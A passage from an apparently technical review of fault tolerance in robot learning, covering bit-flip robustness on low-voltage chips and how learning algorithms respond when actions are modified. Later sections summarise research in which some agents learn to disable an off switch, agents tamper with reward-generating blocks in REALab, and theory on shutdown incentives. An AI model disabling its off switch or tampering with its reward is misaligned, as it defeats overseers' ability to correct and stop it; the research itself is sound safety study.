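Zhong and colleagues trained their policy on weak motors, so the locked joints in their tests were a new type of fault. In simulation, the full system still stayed upright in 91% of runs with a locked joint, compared with 81% with a dead motor, which it had trained on. A locked joint is probably an easier fault, because a stiff leg can support weight, unlike a limp one. Robo-Duet, which has no fault handling, also did much better with locked joints than with dead motors. The real robot fell more often with a locked joint than with a dead motor, but its locked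 joint was in the lower leg, where faults were also hardest in simulation, while its dead motor was in the thigh.

Some designers try to prepare for disturbances they cannot simulate. *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) describes switching off random neurons in the policy network during training so that the policy cannot depend on any one of them.

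A fault estimator can also mistake an unfamiliar fault for a familiar one. If a knee's angle sensor freezes, the reading stops changing whatever the motor does, as it would if the knee had locked. An estimator trained only on motor faults would probably report a motor fault, and the policy would then stop relying on a healthy leg. The estimator would need training examples of frozen sensors to learn to tell the two apart by comparing the reading with other evidence, such as the movement of the body.

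## Should bit errors in the policy's own computation be part of training?

Fault estimators and policies are neural networks, and the processor that runs them can also introduce bit errors. Designers can prepare a policy for these errors by flipping bits in its weights during training. This is worthwhile mainly when errors are very frequent, as on a chip that runs at a very low voltage to save energy. For rare errors, such as those caused by neutrons, protecting the chip's memory and checking its results takes fewer resources.

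### The highest bit and the lowest

Chips in small robots often store each weight as an 8-bit whole number from −128 to 127, which the program multiplies by a fixed scale. The eight bits stand for −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the number 3 is 00000011. Flipping the lowest bit turns the 3 into a 2, and flipping the highest bit turns it into −125. If the scale gives weights between about −1 and 1, the first flip changes the weight from 0.024 to 0.016, which hardly matters, while the second changes it to −0.98.

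The details of the number format affect how much harm a flip does. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) tested this on image classifiers. With 0.5% of the bits flipped, networks using a common 8-bit format misclassified 24.8% of the images. A modified format, which rounds values properly and adapts better to each layer's range, reduced this to 11.3%. Without flips, both formats had an error rate of about 4.4%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

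They also limited the size of the weights during training, which forces the network to spread each decision over more of them. With 1% of the bits flipped, this reduced the error rate from 32.1% to 8.9%. Injecting bit errors during training reduced it only a little further, to 7.4%, so most of the improvement came from limiting the weights.

### Robots that learn on a faulty chip

A drone that adapts to a new building may do part of its training on board, where faults in its chip affect the learning even if nobody planned for them. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) studied such faults in a simulated drone and in an agent that had to reach a goal and avoid traps on a simple grid. The grid agent stored its action values in a table or a small network.

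When the team flipped a small share of the bits in a single early episode, the agent had time to relearn, and the final policy was about as good as usual. Many flips near the end of training ruined the policy. The agent could recover with further training, but the table needed about twice as many episodes as the network to do so.

In a few cases, training with flipped bits led to a higher success rate than training without them. Wan and colleagues suggest that a few flips act as noise and help the agent explore. This is plausible, but they did not compare the flips with a deliberate increase in exploration, which would be easier to control.

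The agent could also adapt to permanent faults, gradually learning another path if stuck bits spoiled the values for a cell on its usual one. In the network, bits stuck at 0 had a negligible effect when they made up less than 0.7% of the total, but bits stuck at 1 noticeably disrupted training at 0.2%. The weights contained about seven times as many 0s as 1s, so a random bit stuck at 0 usually had the right value, while one stuck at 1 was wrong about 88% of the time.

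After training, a bit flip that affected only one decision had a negligible effect on the grid agent because later actions could compensate. A flip in stored memory affected every later decision and did much more harm. In the drone, errors in the camera image were relatively harmless, and errors in the weights did more damage than brief errors in the values passed between layers. A 16-bit format with four bits for the whole-number part was more robust than formats with seven or ten. A flip in the highest of these bits changes a value by 8 with four bits and by 512 with ten.

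A follow-up, *FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022), studied federated learning, in which several robots learn separately and a server repeatedly averages their policies. Errors at the server did more harm than errors in one robot, because averaging dilutes a single robot's error but a server error reaches every robot. The team therefore had the server regularly save a copy of the policy and restore it if rewards dropped for more than half the robots.

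Further learning doesn't repair every error. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused faults in small Q-learning controllers in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*. Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old value, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, a finite error shrinks to a tenth after 22 updates if the new information is correct. But an infinite value stays infinite after any number of updates, and the maximum in the Q-learning target can spread it to other states. In a simulated traffic-light controller, one infinite value spread to about 4% of the table. Accumulated waiting time rose 148-fold and did not recover within 100 episodes. Wang and Zou's robust Q-learning, described earlier, did not prevent such damage.

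### Training a drone for a low-voltage chip

The energy a chip uses is roughly proportional to the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage by 30% roughly halves the energy. But below a certain voltage, V_min, some memory cells start to return wrong bits, and the number of such cells grows exponentially as the voltage falls further. At a given voltage, the same cells on a chip fail every time, but the weak cells differ from chip to chip. Unlike errors caused by neutron strikes, these errors are frequent and persistent, and they result from a choice to run the chip at low voltage.

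Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023), in *BERRY*, trained drone policies to tolerate these errors. They used deep Q-learning, which has a value network for estimating Q(s, a) and an older copy, the target network, for calculating learning targets. The training repeats these steps:

1. Choose an action with the undamaged value network, and store the state, action, reward and next state.
2. Draw a batch of stored steps. Calculate the targets r + γ max Q(s′, b) with the target network, and the gradient that moves the value network's estimates towards them.
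3. Convert the weights of both networks to 8-bit numbers and flip each bit with probability p.
4. Calculate the targets and the gradient again with the damaged networks.
5. Combine the two gradients and use them to update the undamaged weights.
6. At regular intervals, copy the value network into the target network.

The clean pass in step 2 preserves performance on a chip without errors. Stutz and colleagues' method for image classifiers has the same two passes, but no target network. The undamaged network flies the drone in step 1, so the injected errors never cause a crash during this training. The policy therefore learns to calculate the right action despite flipped bits, rather than to stay further from obstacles in case bits flip.

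The table gives the share of simulated flights that reached their destination without a collision, averaged over 500 random patterns of errors.

| Wrong bits | Ordinary training | BERRY |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.05% | 78.2% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

Training with bit errors did not worsen the drone's performance in normal operation, whereas training with broken motors did worsen the walking robots'. A walking robot needs a different gait when a motor fails, but the drone's best flight path stays the same when some of the policy's weights are wrong.

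The most efficient setting was 77% of V_min, where about 0.025% of the bits were wrong, or roughly 2,200 of the policy's 8.8 million. The drone used 15.6% less energy per flight than with the chip at 1 volt and completed 18.5% more missions per battery charge. The chip accounts for only 6.5% of the drone's power, so most of the gain was indirect. A cooler chip needs a smaller heat sink, and a lighter drone can fly faster. At still lower voltages, the policy made more mistakes and the drone took detours. With 1.1% of the bits wrong, a flight used 6.45% more energy than at 1 volt. (The results table has a minus sign here, but its own figures, 56.62 and 53.19 joules, mean an increase.)

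The comparison with 1 volt exaggerates the benefit of tolerating errors. At 77% of V_min, the chip used 3.43 times less energy than at 1 volt. By the square law, the step from V_min down to 77% of it contributes a factor of

(1/0.77)² ≈ 1.69.

The remaining factor of about 2 comes from lowering the voltage to V_min, where there are no bit errors and ordinary training is good enough.

BERRY can also continue training on the low-voltage chip itself, so that the policy adapts to that chip's weak cells. On a larger drone at 70% of V_min, 6,000 steps of this training raised the success rate from 63.8% to 84.8%. The training used 2,711 joules. Each later flight used about 10 joules less than with the offline version at 77% of V_min, so the drone would need about 260 flights to recover that energy. A policy trained only on one chip's errors may also fail on another chip. An image classifier that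 Stutz and colleagues trained on a fixed pattern of bit flips had an error rate of 7.4% with that pattern and 61.6% with random patterns at the same flip rate. BERRY reduces this risk by first training offline with random flips.

### A planner and a controller

Many newer robots combine a language model, which plans the task, with a smaller network that chooses each movement. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) injected errors into such a system, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its planner, with 7.9 billion parameters, divides a task such as making a pickaxe into subtasks. A controller with 61 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning, carries them out over hundreds of steps. The injected errors represent arithmetic mistakes that occur when low voltage makes signals arrive too late. The researchers assumed that the memory is protected.

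The planner began to fail at a bit error rate of about 2 in 100 million, and the controller at about 1 in 10,000, a rate about 5,000 times higher. The controller acts at every step and can often correct a bad action with the next one, but one wrong instruction from the planner can misdirect hundreds of steps.

Errors also distort the planner's internal values more than the controller's. Large language models produce a few values much larger than the rest, and then normalise each layer by its average and spread. In one example, an error moved the average from 5.36 to 9.93, which distorted all the other values in the layer. The controller's values are more even, and a comparable error changed their spread only from 7.05 to 7.21.

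The controller's sensitivity to bit errors varied during a task. Wrong movements did little harm while the agent was looking for a tree, but could ruin the attempt once it was chopping one. The team trained a small network to predict how decisive the next steps would be, and the chip raised its voltage for the decisive ones.

Xie and colleagues did not retrain either model with errors, which they considered too resource-intensive for systems of this size. Instead, they added a circuit that sets impossibly large results to zero, which increased the chip's area by 0.08% and its power use by 0.10%. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the circuit raised the planner's success rate at making a wooden pickaxe from 0% to 85%. They also multiplied some of the planner's weights by a fixed matrix in advance. This spreads unusually large values over many positions without changing the network's output,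 and it adds no overhead during use. With both measures, the planner still worked well when 1% of the bits were wrong.

The voltage regulators added 0.13% to the area and 0.14% to the power. Together, the measures reduced the energy used for computation by 40.6% on average, with no loss of task success. All these results come from simulation.

### Protection outside training

A common type of error-correcting memory adds eight bits to every 64-bit word, which lets it correct one wrong bit per word and detect two. *FT-Pilot* (2026) describes this as the most mature and widely used protection for memory. It works well against neutron strikes because two strikes rarely hit the same word before the chip can correct the first error. But Stutz and colleagues calculate that at a bit error rate of 1%, 13.5% of 64-bit words have at least two wrong bits, which is more than this memory can correct.

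BERRY's error rates are much lower than that. The policy fills about 137,500 words of memory. If 0.025% of the bits are wrong at random positions, only about 17 of these words have two or more errors, ignoring the extra bits. Error-correcting memory would leave about 34 wrong bits out of 2,200. At 0.1%, it would leave about 540 out of 8,800, and the ordinary policy would probably do about as well as BERRY. Wan and colleagues did not make this comparison. The correction itself uses some energy, and it works less well on chips whose weak cells cluster.

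Designers can protect the calculation itself by running it on two processors and comparing the results, or on three and taking a majority vote, as is common in flight computers. Tesla's driving chip, for example, duplicates its entire processing logic (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024, *VAP*). This catches most errors but more than doubles the chip area and energy. The extra weight can be too much for a small drone. In the federated study, tripling the hardware reduced the safe flight distance by 9.3% on one drone model and by 87.8% on a smaller one, compared with a simple range check.

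Repeating the calculation on one processor avoids the weight of extra processors but takes more time. In an example from *VAP*, a vehicle moving at 5.6 metres per second needs 164 milliseconds to react and can avoid an obstacle 5 metres away. Doing every calculation twice would increase that distance by about 0.9 metres. Repetition also cannot detect a low-voltage memory error, because the same weak cell gives the same wrong bit each time.

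Protecting only the most sensitive steps takes much less computation than protecting all of them. In the driving software that Wan and colleagues tested, errors in the last two control steps reached the final output 71% and 80% of the time. Each of these steps takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, so repeating them adds almost no delay. Image processing takes far longer but tolerates errors better. Sensitive steps are harder to separate from tolerant ones in a single network that turns camera images directly into actions, though its last layer is a natural candidate for extra protection.

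Redundant copies also leave some faults uncorrected. In the traffic-light controller, Slooff and colleagues kept three copies of the table and used a majority vote, which corrected all 72 faults that affected a stored value. The vote cannot correct a wrong reward that goes to all three copies, and a fault in the voting program could make it fail.

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a range check that lowers any value above the range seen in normal operation to the top of that range. In one test, a bit flip changed a car's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and the check brought it back to 156.91°. The check cut the share of injected faults that led to a wrong output from 14.92% to 0.44% in image classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in driving networks. It added about 0.5% to the computation needed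 to run the networks.

In the 2021 navigation study, a range check on the weights doubled the grid agent's success rate under faults and increased the drone's flight distance by 39%, and it added less than 3% to the running time. *MAVFI* (2021) reports that similar checks on a drone recovered up to 73% of the flight time lost to silent corruption. Such checks miss wrong values within the normal range. For example, if a layer already contains weights near −125, the check won't catch a 3 that turns into −125.

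Designers can handle crashes with the watchdogs mentioned earlier, which are timers that restart the program if it doesn't reset them regularly. During the restart, a separate simple controller has to keep the robot safe. A four-legged robot can lie down, but a drone has to stay in the air until its computer is back or land without it. Since a watchdog misses silent corruption, it would have caught only about a third of the errors in the Half-Cheetah neutron tests.

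### Which protection at which error rate?

The boundaries in this table are rough, because they depend on the network and on where its errors occur.

| Approach | Main cost | What it misses | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One extra bit for every eight | Errors in the calculation, several errors in one word | Neutron strikes, and scattered memory errors up to about 0.1% of bits |
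| Double or triple computation | Two or three times the hardware and energy | Errors in shared inputs or in the vote | Rare errors in machines that can carry the weight, or only the last control steps |
| Range check | Up to about 3% more running time | Wrong values within the normal range | Almost any rate, usually with another protection |
| Watchdog | A timer and a safe fallback | Silent corruption | Occasional crashes |
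| Bit errors in training | A second pass in each training step | Crashes, and some of the largest errors | About 0.01% to 0.5% of bits, in small networks without enough other protection |

Injecting errors in training helps little against neutron strikes. With 0.01% of its bits wrong, or about 880 bits, the ordinary version of the drone's policy had a success rate 4.4 percentage points lower. If the effects of separate flips are additive, one random flip causes about one extra failure in 20,000 flights. The much higher failure rates from the neutron beam count only strikes that had already changed the policy's output. A few bits are far more dangerous than the average, but error-correcting memory protects them just as well as the others.

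Training with bit errors makes the most sense when errors are too frequent for error-correcting memory and the network is small enough to retrain. With 0.5% of bits wrong, policies trained with BERRY had a success rate about 31 percentage points higher than those trained normally. At that error rate, however, the drone used only 0.4% less flight energy than at 1 volt and completed 10% fewer missions per charge, so raising the voltage would be better.

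## Will a policy trained with faults learn to avoid them?

In BERRY's training, injected errors never caused a drone to crash, so the drones learned no extra caution. Other policies train with faults that do cause losses, and some still never learn to avoid the cause. The outcome depends on the learning algorithm and on whether its training records contain the action the policy chose or the one the machine carried out.

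### The action chosen and the action carried out

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define the modified-action MDP, an ordinary MDP with one added function. P(ã | π, s) is the probability that the machine carries out action ã in state s when its policy is π. Without faults, this is simply π(ã | s). If a fault turns a chosen action a into ã with probability D(ã | s, a), like the dropped recharge command described earlier, then

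P(ã | π, s) = Σ π(a | s) D(ã | s, a),

with the sum over the chosen actions a. The function can also depend on the whole policy, not just on its choice in the current state. Langlois and Everitt's examples include damaged actuators, errors from compressing a network to fit a small chip, and a human supervisor who overrides dangerous actions. In this model, a damaged motor and a supervisor are the same kind of thing, since both change what the machine does without changing the policy.

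They analyse three algorithms that learn values Q(s, a). After each step, all three adjust the value of the action that the machine carried out, but they move it towards different targets:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, b), with the maximum over all next actions b.
- Virtual SARSA uses r + γQ(s′, b), where b is a fresh draw from the policy, whether or not the machine carries it out.
- Empirical SARSA uses r + γQ(s′, ã′), where ã′ is the action that the machine carries out next.

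Faults of this kind change which action the machine carries out, but the reward and next state that follow an executed action have the same probabilities as in the nominal model. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best next action, as if the machine were certain to carry it out. The function P does not appear in this calculation, so the values converge to the solution of the nominal Bellman equation. Virtual SARSA reaches the same values because its policy comes to choose the best action, so the next action it samples is the one with the highest value. Only empirical SARSA's target includes the effect of later faults.

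An evolution strategy has no such target. It compares policies by their total reward, which already includes whatever the faults cost.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive through a puddle to collect an extra parcel worth 5, or take an equally long dry route. Delivering its main load on the next step is worth 50, and γ is 0.9. After the puddle, the wet motor controller carries out only one "forward" command in ten. Otherwise the robot stands still, which costs 1, and tries again. The true value v of being wet satisfies

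v = 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9v),

so v is about 21.6. The puddle route is worth 5 + 0.9 × 21.6, or about 24.4, and the dry route is worth 45.

| Algorithm | Learned value, puddle route | Learned value, dry route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 50 | 45 | puddle |
| Virtual SARSA | 50 | 45 | puddle |
| Empirical SARSA | 24.4 | 45 | dry |
| Evolution strategy | 24.4 | 45 | dry |

When the controller drops a command, Q-learning records the action as "stand still". The value of "forward" changes only when the robot moves, so it stays at 50. More training would not help, because getting stuck never lowers that value.

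The convergence proof requires the machine to keep carrying out every action in every state, which a dead motor prevents. If the wet controller dropped all "forward" commands, the value of "forward" in that state would stay at its initial setting. A robot whose table started with zeros would take the dry route, and one whose table started with 50s would take the route through the puddle. A neural network would probably estimate the missing value from dry states, which would again put it close to 50.

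Empirical SARSA accounts for faults in later steps, but not in the current one. Suppose "fast" gives a reward of 10 but reaches the motors as "stop" half the time, which gives -20, while "slow" reliably gives 6. The algorithm values "fast" at 10 because it attributes the losses to "stop", so it chooses "fast" and gets -5 on average. One step earlier, its estimates correctly include that loss, so it avoids the situation, even though choosing "slow" would have given 6. An evolution strategy would find "slow" if its search went well, but the search can also get stuck on a mediocre policy.

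For some faults, empirical SARSA has no policy to converge to. An appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* describes a machine that replaces an action with a harmful one only if the policy always chooses the original action, a little like a motor that overheats only under constant use. As long as the policy sometimes chooses something else, the original action looks best, so the policy moves towards choosing it every time. The machine then starts replacing the action, and it stops looking best.

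### The whisky and the off switch

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on two small grid tasks adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 50. One task has a bottle of whisky on the direct path to the goal, which represents damage that an agent does to itself. Drinking it gives a reward of 5, but afterwards the agent's actions are random 90% of the time.

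In the other task, the agent passes through a cell where an interruption has a 50% chance of holding it in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A longer route leads past a button that disables the interruption. Since an interrupted episode earns about −100, pressing the button raises the average reward considerably. Leike and colleagues still want the agent not to press the button, because the interruption represents people in a warehouse switching off a robot to prevent collisions.

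| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual SARSA | no | yes |
| Empirical SARSA | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

No algorithm behaved as intended in both tasks. Some avoided the whisky because their values or scores included the effect of later action modifications, but this also made pressing the button worthwhile. The algorithms that ignored the interruption also ignored the effect of the whisky.

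Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. Virtual SARSA is a counterexample because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. An algorithm takes the modification into account only if the executed action enters its update target.

The original experiments used neural networks. Rainbow, an extension of deep Q-learning, drank the whisky and did not press the button, but it avoided the whisky when trained with a SARSA target. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. These results came from the same kind of small grid, so we can infer little from them about how reliably the pattern holds for a walking robot.

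Two programming details mattered. Rainbow normally adds up the real rewards of several steps before it uses an estimate. With three steps, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky because the real rewards already reflect some of the random actions, so the team switched to single steps. They also had to change the program so that, during an interruption, Rainbow learned from the forced action, "up", rather than the "left" it had proposed. An engineer who uses a standard library may make both choices without noticing.

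*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives Orseau and Armstrong's formal definition of indifference to interruptions: an agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it learns a policy that would be optimal if no interruption happened again. Q-learning meets this definition if it explores enough. If we replace "interruption" with "fault", the definition describes a policy that is optimal in the nominal model. This is desirable when the interruption is an off switch, but not when the fault is a motor failure that the robot can cause, because the robot would not learn to avoid it.

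### Recording the chosen action

Langlois and Everitt's solution is to change the records so that the learner stores the action the policy chose. Any difference between choice and execution then becomes part of the environment's transitions, and Q-learning learns the best policy for the altered transition probabilities that a modeller would write down for a dropped command. In the puddle example, Q-learning now uses records in which "forward" usually leaves a wet robot where it was. The value of "forward" for a wet robot falls to 21.6, the value of the puddle route falls to 24.4, and Q-learning takes the dry route.

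A designer can therefore choose, for each kind of modification, whether the policy learns about it. Suppose the policy chooses "forward", a supervisor presses a stop button that changes the command to "stop", and a sticky brake then lets the robot roll on. If the records list "stop" as the action, Q-learning learns about the brake but treats the stop as the policy's own choice. If they list "forward", it learns about both the button and the brake, and if they list "roll on", it learns about neither.

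This works only if the modification depends on nothing except the state and the chosen action. A motor that overheats with use can qualify if the state includes its temperature. A flipped network weight does not qualify, because its effect changes as the policy learns. Neither does a supervisor who inspects the whole network before allowing the robot to move. No fixed set of transition probabilities can describe the last two cases.

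Some interruptions also have no equivalent among the agent's actions. If an off switch cuts the power, the records might show that "forward" led to standing still for an hour, and an agent trained with Q-learning would then learn to avoid the switch. The designer could record the hour as a series of "stand still" actions, if that action exists, or leave the hour out of the training data.

Most of the robot training described earlier used PPO, a policy-gradient method, and Langlois and Everitt's theorems do not cover such methods. But Langlois and Everitt did test REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, on a machine that was more likely to carry out an action the less often the policy chose it. The three actions had rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA always chose the action with the highest reward and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly chose the action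 with the lowest reward and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices between the actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave this result for others to explain.

In simulated fault training, this gap in the theory is less serious than it looks. The simulator weakens the motor after the policy issues its command, and PPO normally learns from the command. The weak motor is therefore part of the environment's transitions, and the policy can learn to avoid whatever weakens it. But most of these simulators break a motor at random, so the policy only learns to walk with a dead motor. It would learn to spare the motor only if its behaviour affected the chance of a failure, as in the planning models with wheels and tracks.

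### An agent with no place in its own model

All the algorithms so far could, with suitable records, learn that an action damages the machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a standard for general intelligence, has a more basic difficulty. It considers every environment in a very large class, including all those that a computer program could simulate, and chooses actions with the highest expected reward across them. No computer can run it exactly. Its prediction is

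ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

where e is what the agent observes at a step, including the reward, a is its action, ν is a possible environment, and the weight w(ν) is larger for simpler environments. The actions to the right of the double bar are inputs. An environment has to explain the observations, but not where the actions come from.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. None of the environments AIXI considers contains the computer it runs on. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would therefore drop an anvil on its own head at some point, just to see what happened, which is known as the anvil problem.

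The class of environments AIXI considers includes some in which all reward stops once an anvil falls on a certain box. AIXI could therefore avoid the anvil if its experience were evidence for those environments. But it cannot reason that the box contains its processor, that crushed processors stop calculating, and that its later actions would therefore not be the ones it plans now. It also cannot learn this by trial and error, because the first trial would destroy its processor.

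One possible fix is to model the agent's actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter analyse a version called joint AIXI, which predicts the whole sequence of both with one distribution. It weights each hypothesis partly by how well it predicted the agent's actions, so a hypothesis that predicts actions well can keep a large weight even if it is worse at predicting their consequences.

They prove that this can prevent joint AIXI's distribution from learning even a trivial environment, in which the reward is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. For some endless sequences of actions, the probability that the distribution gives to the correct rewards shrinks towards zero. AIXI's ordinary distribution learns the rule whatever the actions are. No program could generate the sequences that cause the failure, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. If the joint distribution's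 probabilities are rescaled to add up to one at every step, it learns every deterministic environment in the class. Nobody knows whether it would also learn every environment with randomness.

These theorems do not prove that AIXI would drop the anvil. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that joint AIXI was meant to illustrate the failures of one approach, not to be a good solution. Wyeth and Hutter themselves favour reflective AIXI, which uses a special oracle so that the agent is among the things it can predict. A program that keeps improving its answer can approximate reflective AIXI, but reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power.

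#### Recalculating past choices

Wyeth has also argued that a smaller change may solve the anvil problem in practice. The change is to AIXI's off-policy behaviour, meaning what it does after a history that includes actions it would not have chosen. Suppose engineers interfere with AIXI's circuits, and its arm moves left when it had calculated that it should move right. Under the usual definition, AIXI treats "left" as the action it took and continues from there. It learns what follows from moving left, but nothing about its circuits.

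In Wyeth's version, AIXI ignores the recorded action and recalculates what it would have chosen, given what it had observed. The history then contains "right", followed by an observation of the arm moving left. AIXI has to attribute the mismatch to the environment, and the simplest explanation is that interfering with a certain box changes how the arm moves. After a few harmless experiments of this kind, the agent could infer that crushing the box would change the arm's movements permanently.

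Wyeth proves that if the interference follows a computable rule, the altered agent does exactly as well as an undisturbed AIXI would in an environment that includes the interference. As in Q-learning, the remedy is to record the chosen action in the history, so that the fault becomes part of the environment and the agent can learn about it.

The proof assumes that the agent can recalculate its choices perfectly, which no real machine could do. An approximate version with a faster computer might find that its earlier choices were mistakes and treat them as interference. It could then conclude that more computing power protects it from interference, though Wyeth has not proved that this would happen. The agent also needs to see its own body, and engineers need to run the harmless experiments before it has access to an anvil. Hutter doubts that the original AIXI has a serious problem, since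 people who believed in immaterial souls still mostly looked after their bodies.

### Putting the agent's parts into the model

*Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) takes a more direct approach and includes the agent in the model. An agent consists of a set of actions, a set of sensors and a "brain", which is the learning program with its current contents. The transition function takes the state, the agents and their actions, and returns the next state and the next agents. A step can therefore remove a motor, add a camera or erase a memory.

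Miles's version of the whisky task has no episodes, so the effect of a drink never wears off by itself. Ordinary Q-learning could not avoid the whisky. When Miles added coffee, which restored the normal rate of random actions, Q-learning learned to drink the coffee and then stay away from the whisky. It could do this because the whisky left its learned values intact. Q-learning could not learn to avoid soap, which erased those values, because each time the agent touched the soap, it lost everything it had learned, including what it had learned about the soap.

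An algorithm called just-copy-it avoids this by testing each action that would modify the agent on a simpler clone. The clone takes the action, and the algorithm records the clone's rewards for a fixed time. It accepts the modification only if the clone does better than the original did. The agent learned to avoid the soap and to accept useful changes, such as legs that covered two squares at a time. In one run it drank the whisky anyway, because the clone was lucky. It also refused a better camera, because the clone could not learn to use the extra information before the test ended.

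The method requires knowing in advance which actions modify the agent and having a way to copy it. A fleet of identical robots could provide something like the copies, though some of the robots would break. This approach would miss damage that takes a long time to appear, such as Miles's example of a bomb that goes off after a million steps.

Including the brain also gives the model an enormous number of states. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves, a table of action values has 400 entries. If each entry takes eight bits, the table has 2³²⁰⁰ possible contents, each a different state of the agent. The model is still easy to simulate, because the program follows one history at a time, but calculating the best policy by going through every state is infeasible.

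The definition permits contradictions. One agent's sensor could report the opposite of a second agent's sensor while the second copies the first, and no pair of readings would satisfy both. Miles suggests limiting the computing resources of brains and sensors to rule out such cases. The parts are also indivisible, so a scratched camera has to be modelled as a new kind of camera that the agent knows nothing about.

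### Faults that pay

A policy learns to avoid a fault only if the fault lowers the reward the learner receives. A short circuit that makes the can robot's counter register extra cans raises that reward, so more training would make the robot better at causing the short circuit.

Kumar and colleagues model this with the corrupt feedback MDP. At each step the agent may send a query k, such as a question about a possible action. The designer's feedback function gives a true answer d, but the agent receives c(s′, k, d), where the corruption function c depends on the new state s′. The agent's actions affect the state, so they can also affect the corruption. The feedback may be a reward, a demonstration or advice about an action. A separate true reward measures how well the agent did.

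The REALab simulator represents the reward as the distance between two blocks along one axis, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other shifts all later readings. The task was to collect apples, but an agent that learned from the reward in the ordinary way went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. An agent that imitated demonstrations left the blocks alone. A third agent, which followed advice on the value of each immediate action, collected apples until it came close to a block and then picked up the block.

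For a hardware designer, the third result is the most worrying, because the agent would pass any test in which it stayed away from the blocks. REALab stays manageable because it includes only part of the agent. The agent can move the blocks but cannot alter its own program or internal calculations, and each pair of blocks carries only one number. The team also had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, since agents that never came near the blocks did not discover that tampering was possible.

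### Self-protection and the off switch

The case for letting a policy learn about damage is that a policy that ignores it can lose a lot of reward. In the puddle example, Q-learning gives up 20.6 of a possible 45 on every trip. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses modified-action MDPs as causal diagrams, concludes that it is generally suboptimal for an agent to ignore the mechanism that overrides its decisions. When the damage is self-inflicted, the reward also matches the designer's interests, because a robot that protects its motors earns more and costs less to repair.

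Leike and colleagues point out that if shutdown gives an agent a return of zero, the agent gains by preventing shutdown when it expects a positive return and by causing it when it expects a negative one. Langlois and Everitt consider it useful that some algorithms ignore interruptions, because an agent that ignores them has no reason to resist them or depend on them. For example, a self-driving car whose supervisor corrects it during training should not learn that someone will always steer it back onto the road.

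That blindness has to be limited to the right events. If a supervisor always blocks a dangerous action, the car never carries it out and so never learns that it is dangerous, as with the dead motor. The supervisor would have to let some mistakes through, at least in a simulator, or the designer would have to add a penalty for attempting them.

Another option is to let the agent learn about both kinds of event and change the reward so that disabling an off switch lowers the agent's total reward. Leike and colleagues suggest teaching this through human feedback. The agent would then have to recognise other ways of disabling a switch that nobody had penalised, and the feedback would have to be safe from tampering. Choosing what to record avoids both requirements, but only for algorithms such as Q-learning that already ignore action modifications.

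It also requires someone to label each event correctly, which hardware can make difficult. A loose wire in the emergency stop circuit halts the robot just as pressing the button does. Labelling these halts as faults may teach the robot to drive gently over bumps, which is useful, or to disable the circuit if it can, which is dangerous. Labelling them as interruptions removes both incentives, but an engineer then has to find the loose wire.

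## How can a very small failure probability be tested?

Whatever a policy has learned about faults, someone has to measure how often it fails before people rely on it. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure probability that a clean record still allows, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

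A robot that succeeds twenty times in a row could still have a failure probability of up to 14% (*Physical AI*, 2026). Showing that it fails less than once in ten million trials takes about 30 million trials without a failure. Estimating the probability takes more trials, because it requires observing failures. If the robot fails once in ten million trials on average, observing ten failures takes about 100 million trials, and the estimate still has a standard error of 32% of its value.

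Comparing two reliable policies also takes many episodes. He and colleagues studied a simulated four-legged robot that failed 3.6 times per 10,000 episodes with its original policy. If a new policy failed a third less often, random testing would need about 170,000 episodes of each policy for the difference to be twice its standard error.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. A million clean runs on one processor are good evidence about that processor, but they would not reveal that one in 1,000 processors of the same type has a defect.

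### Learning from weaker versions

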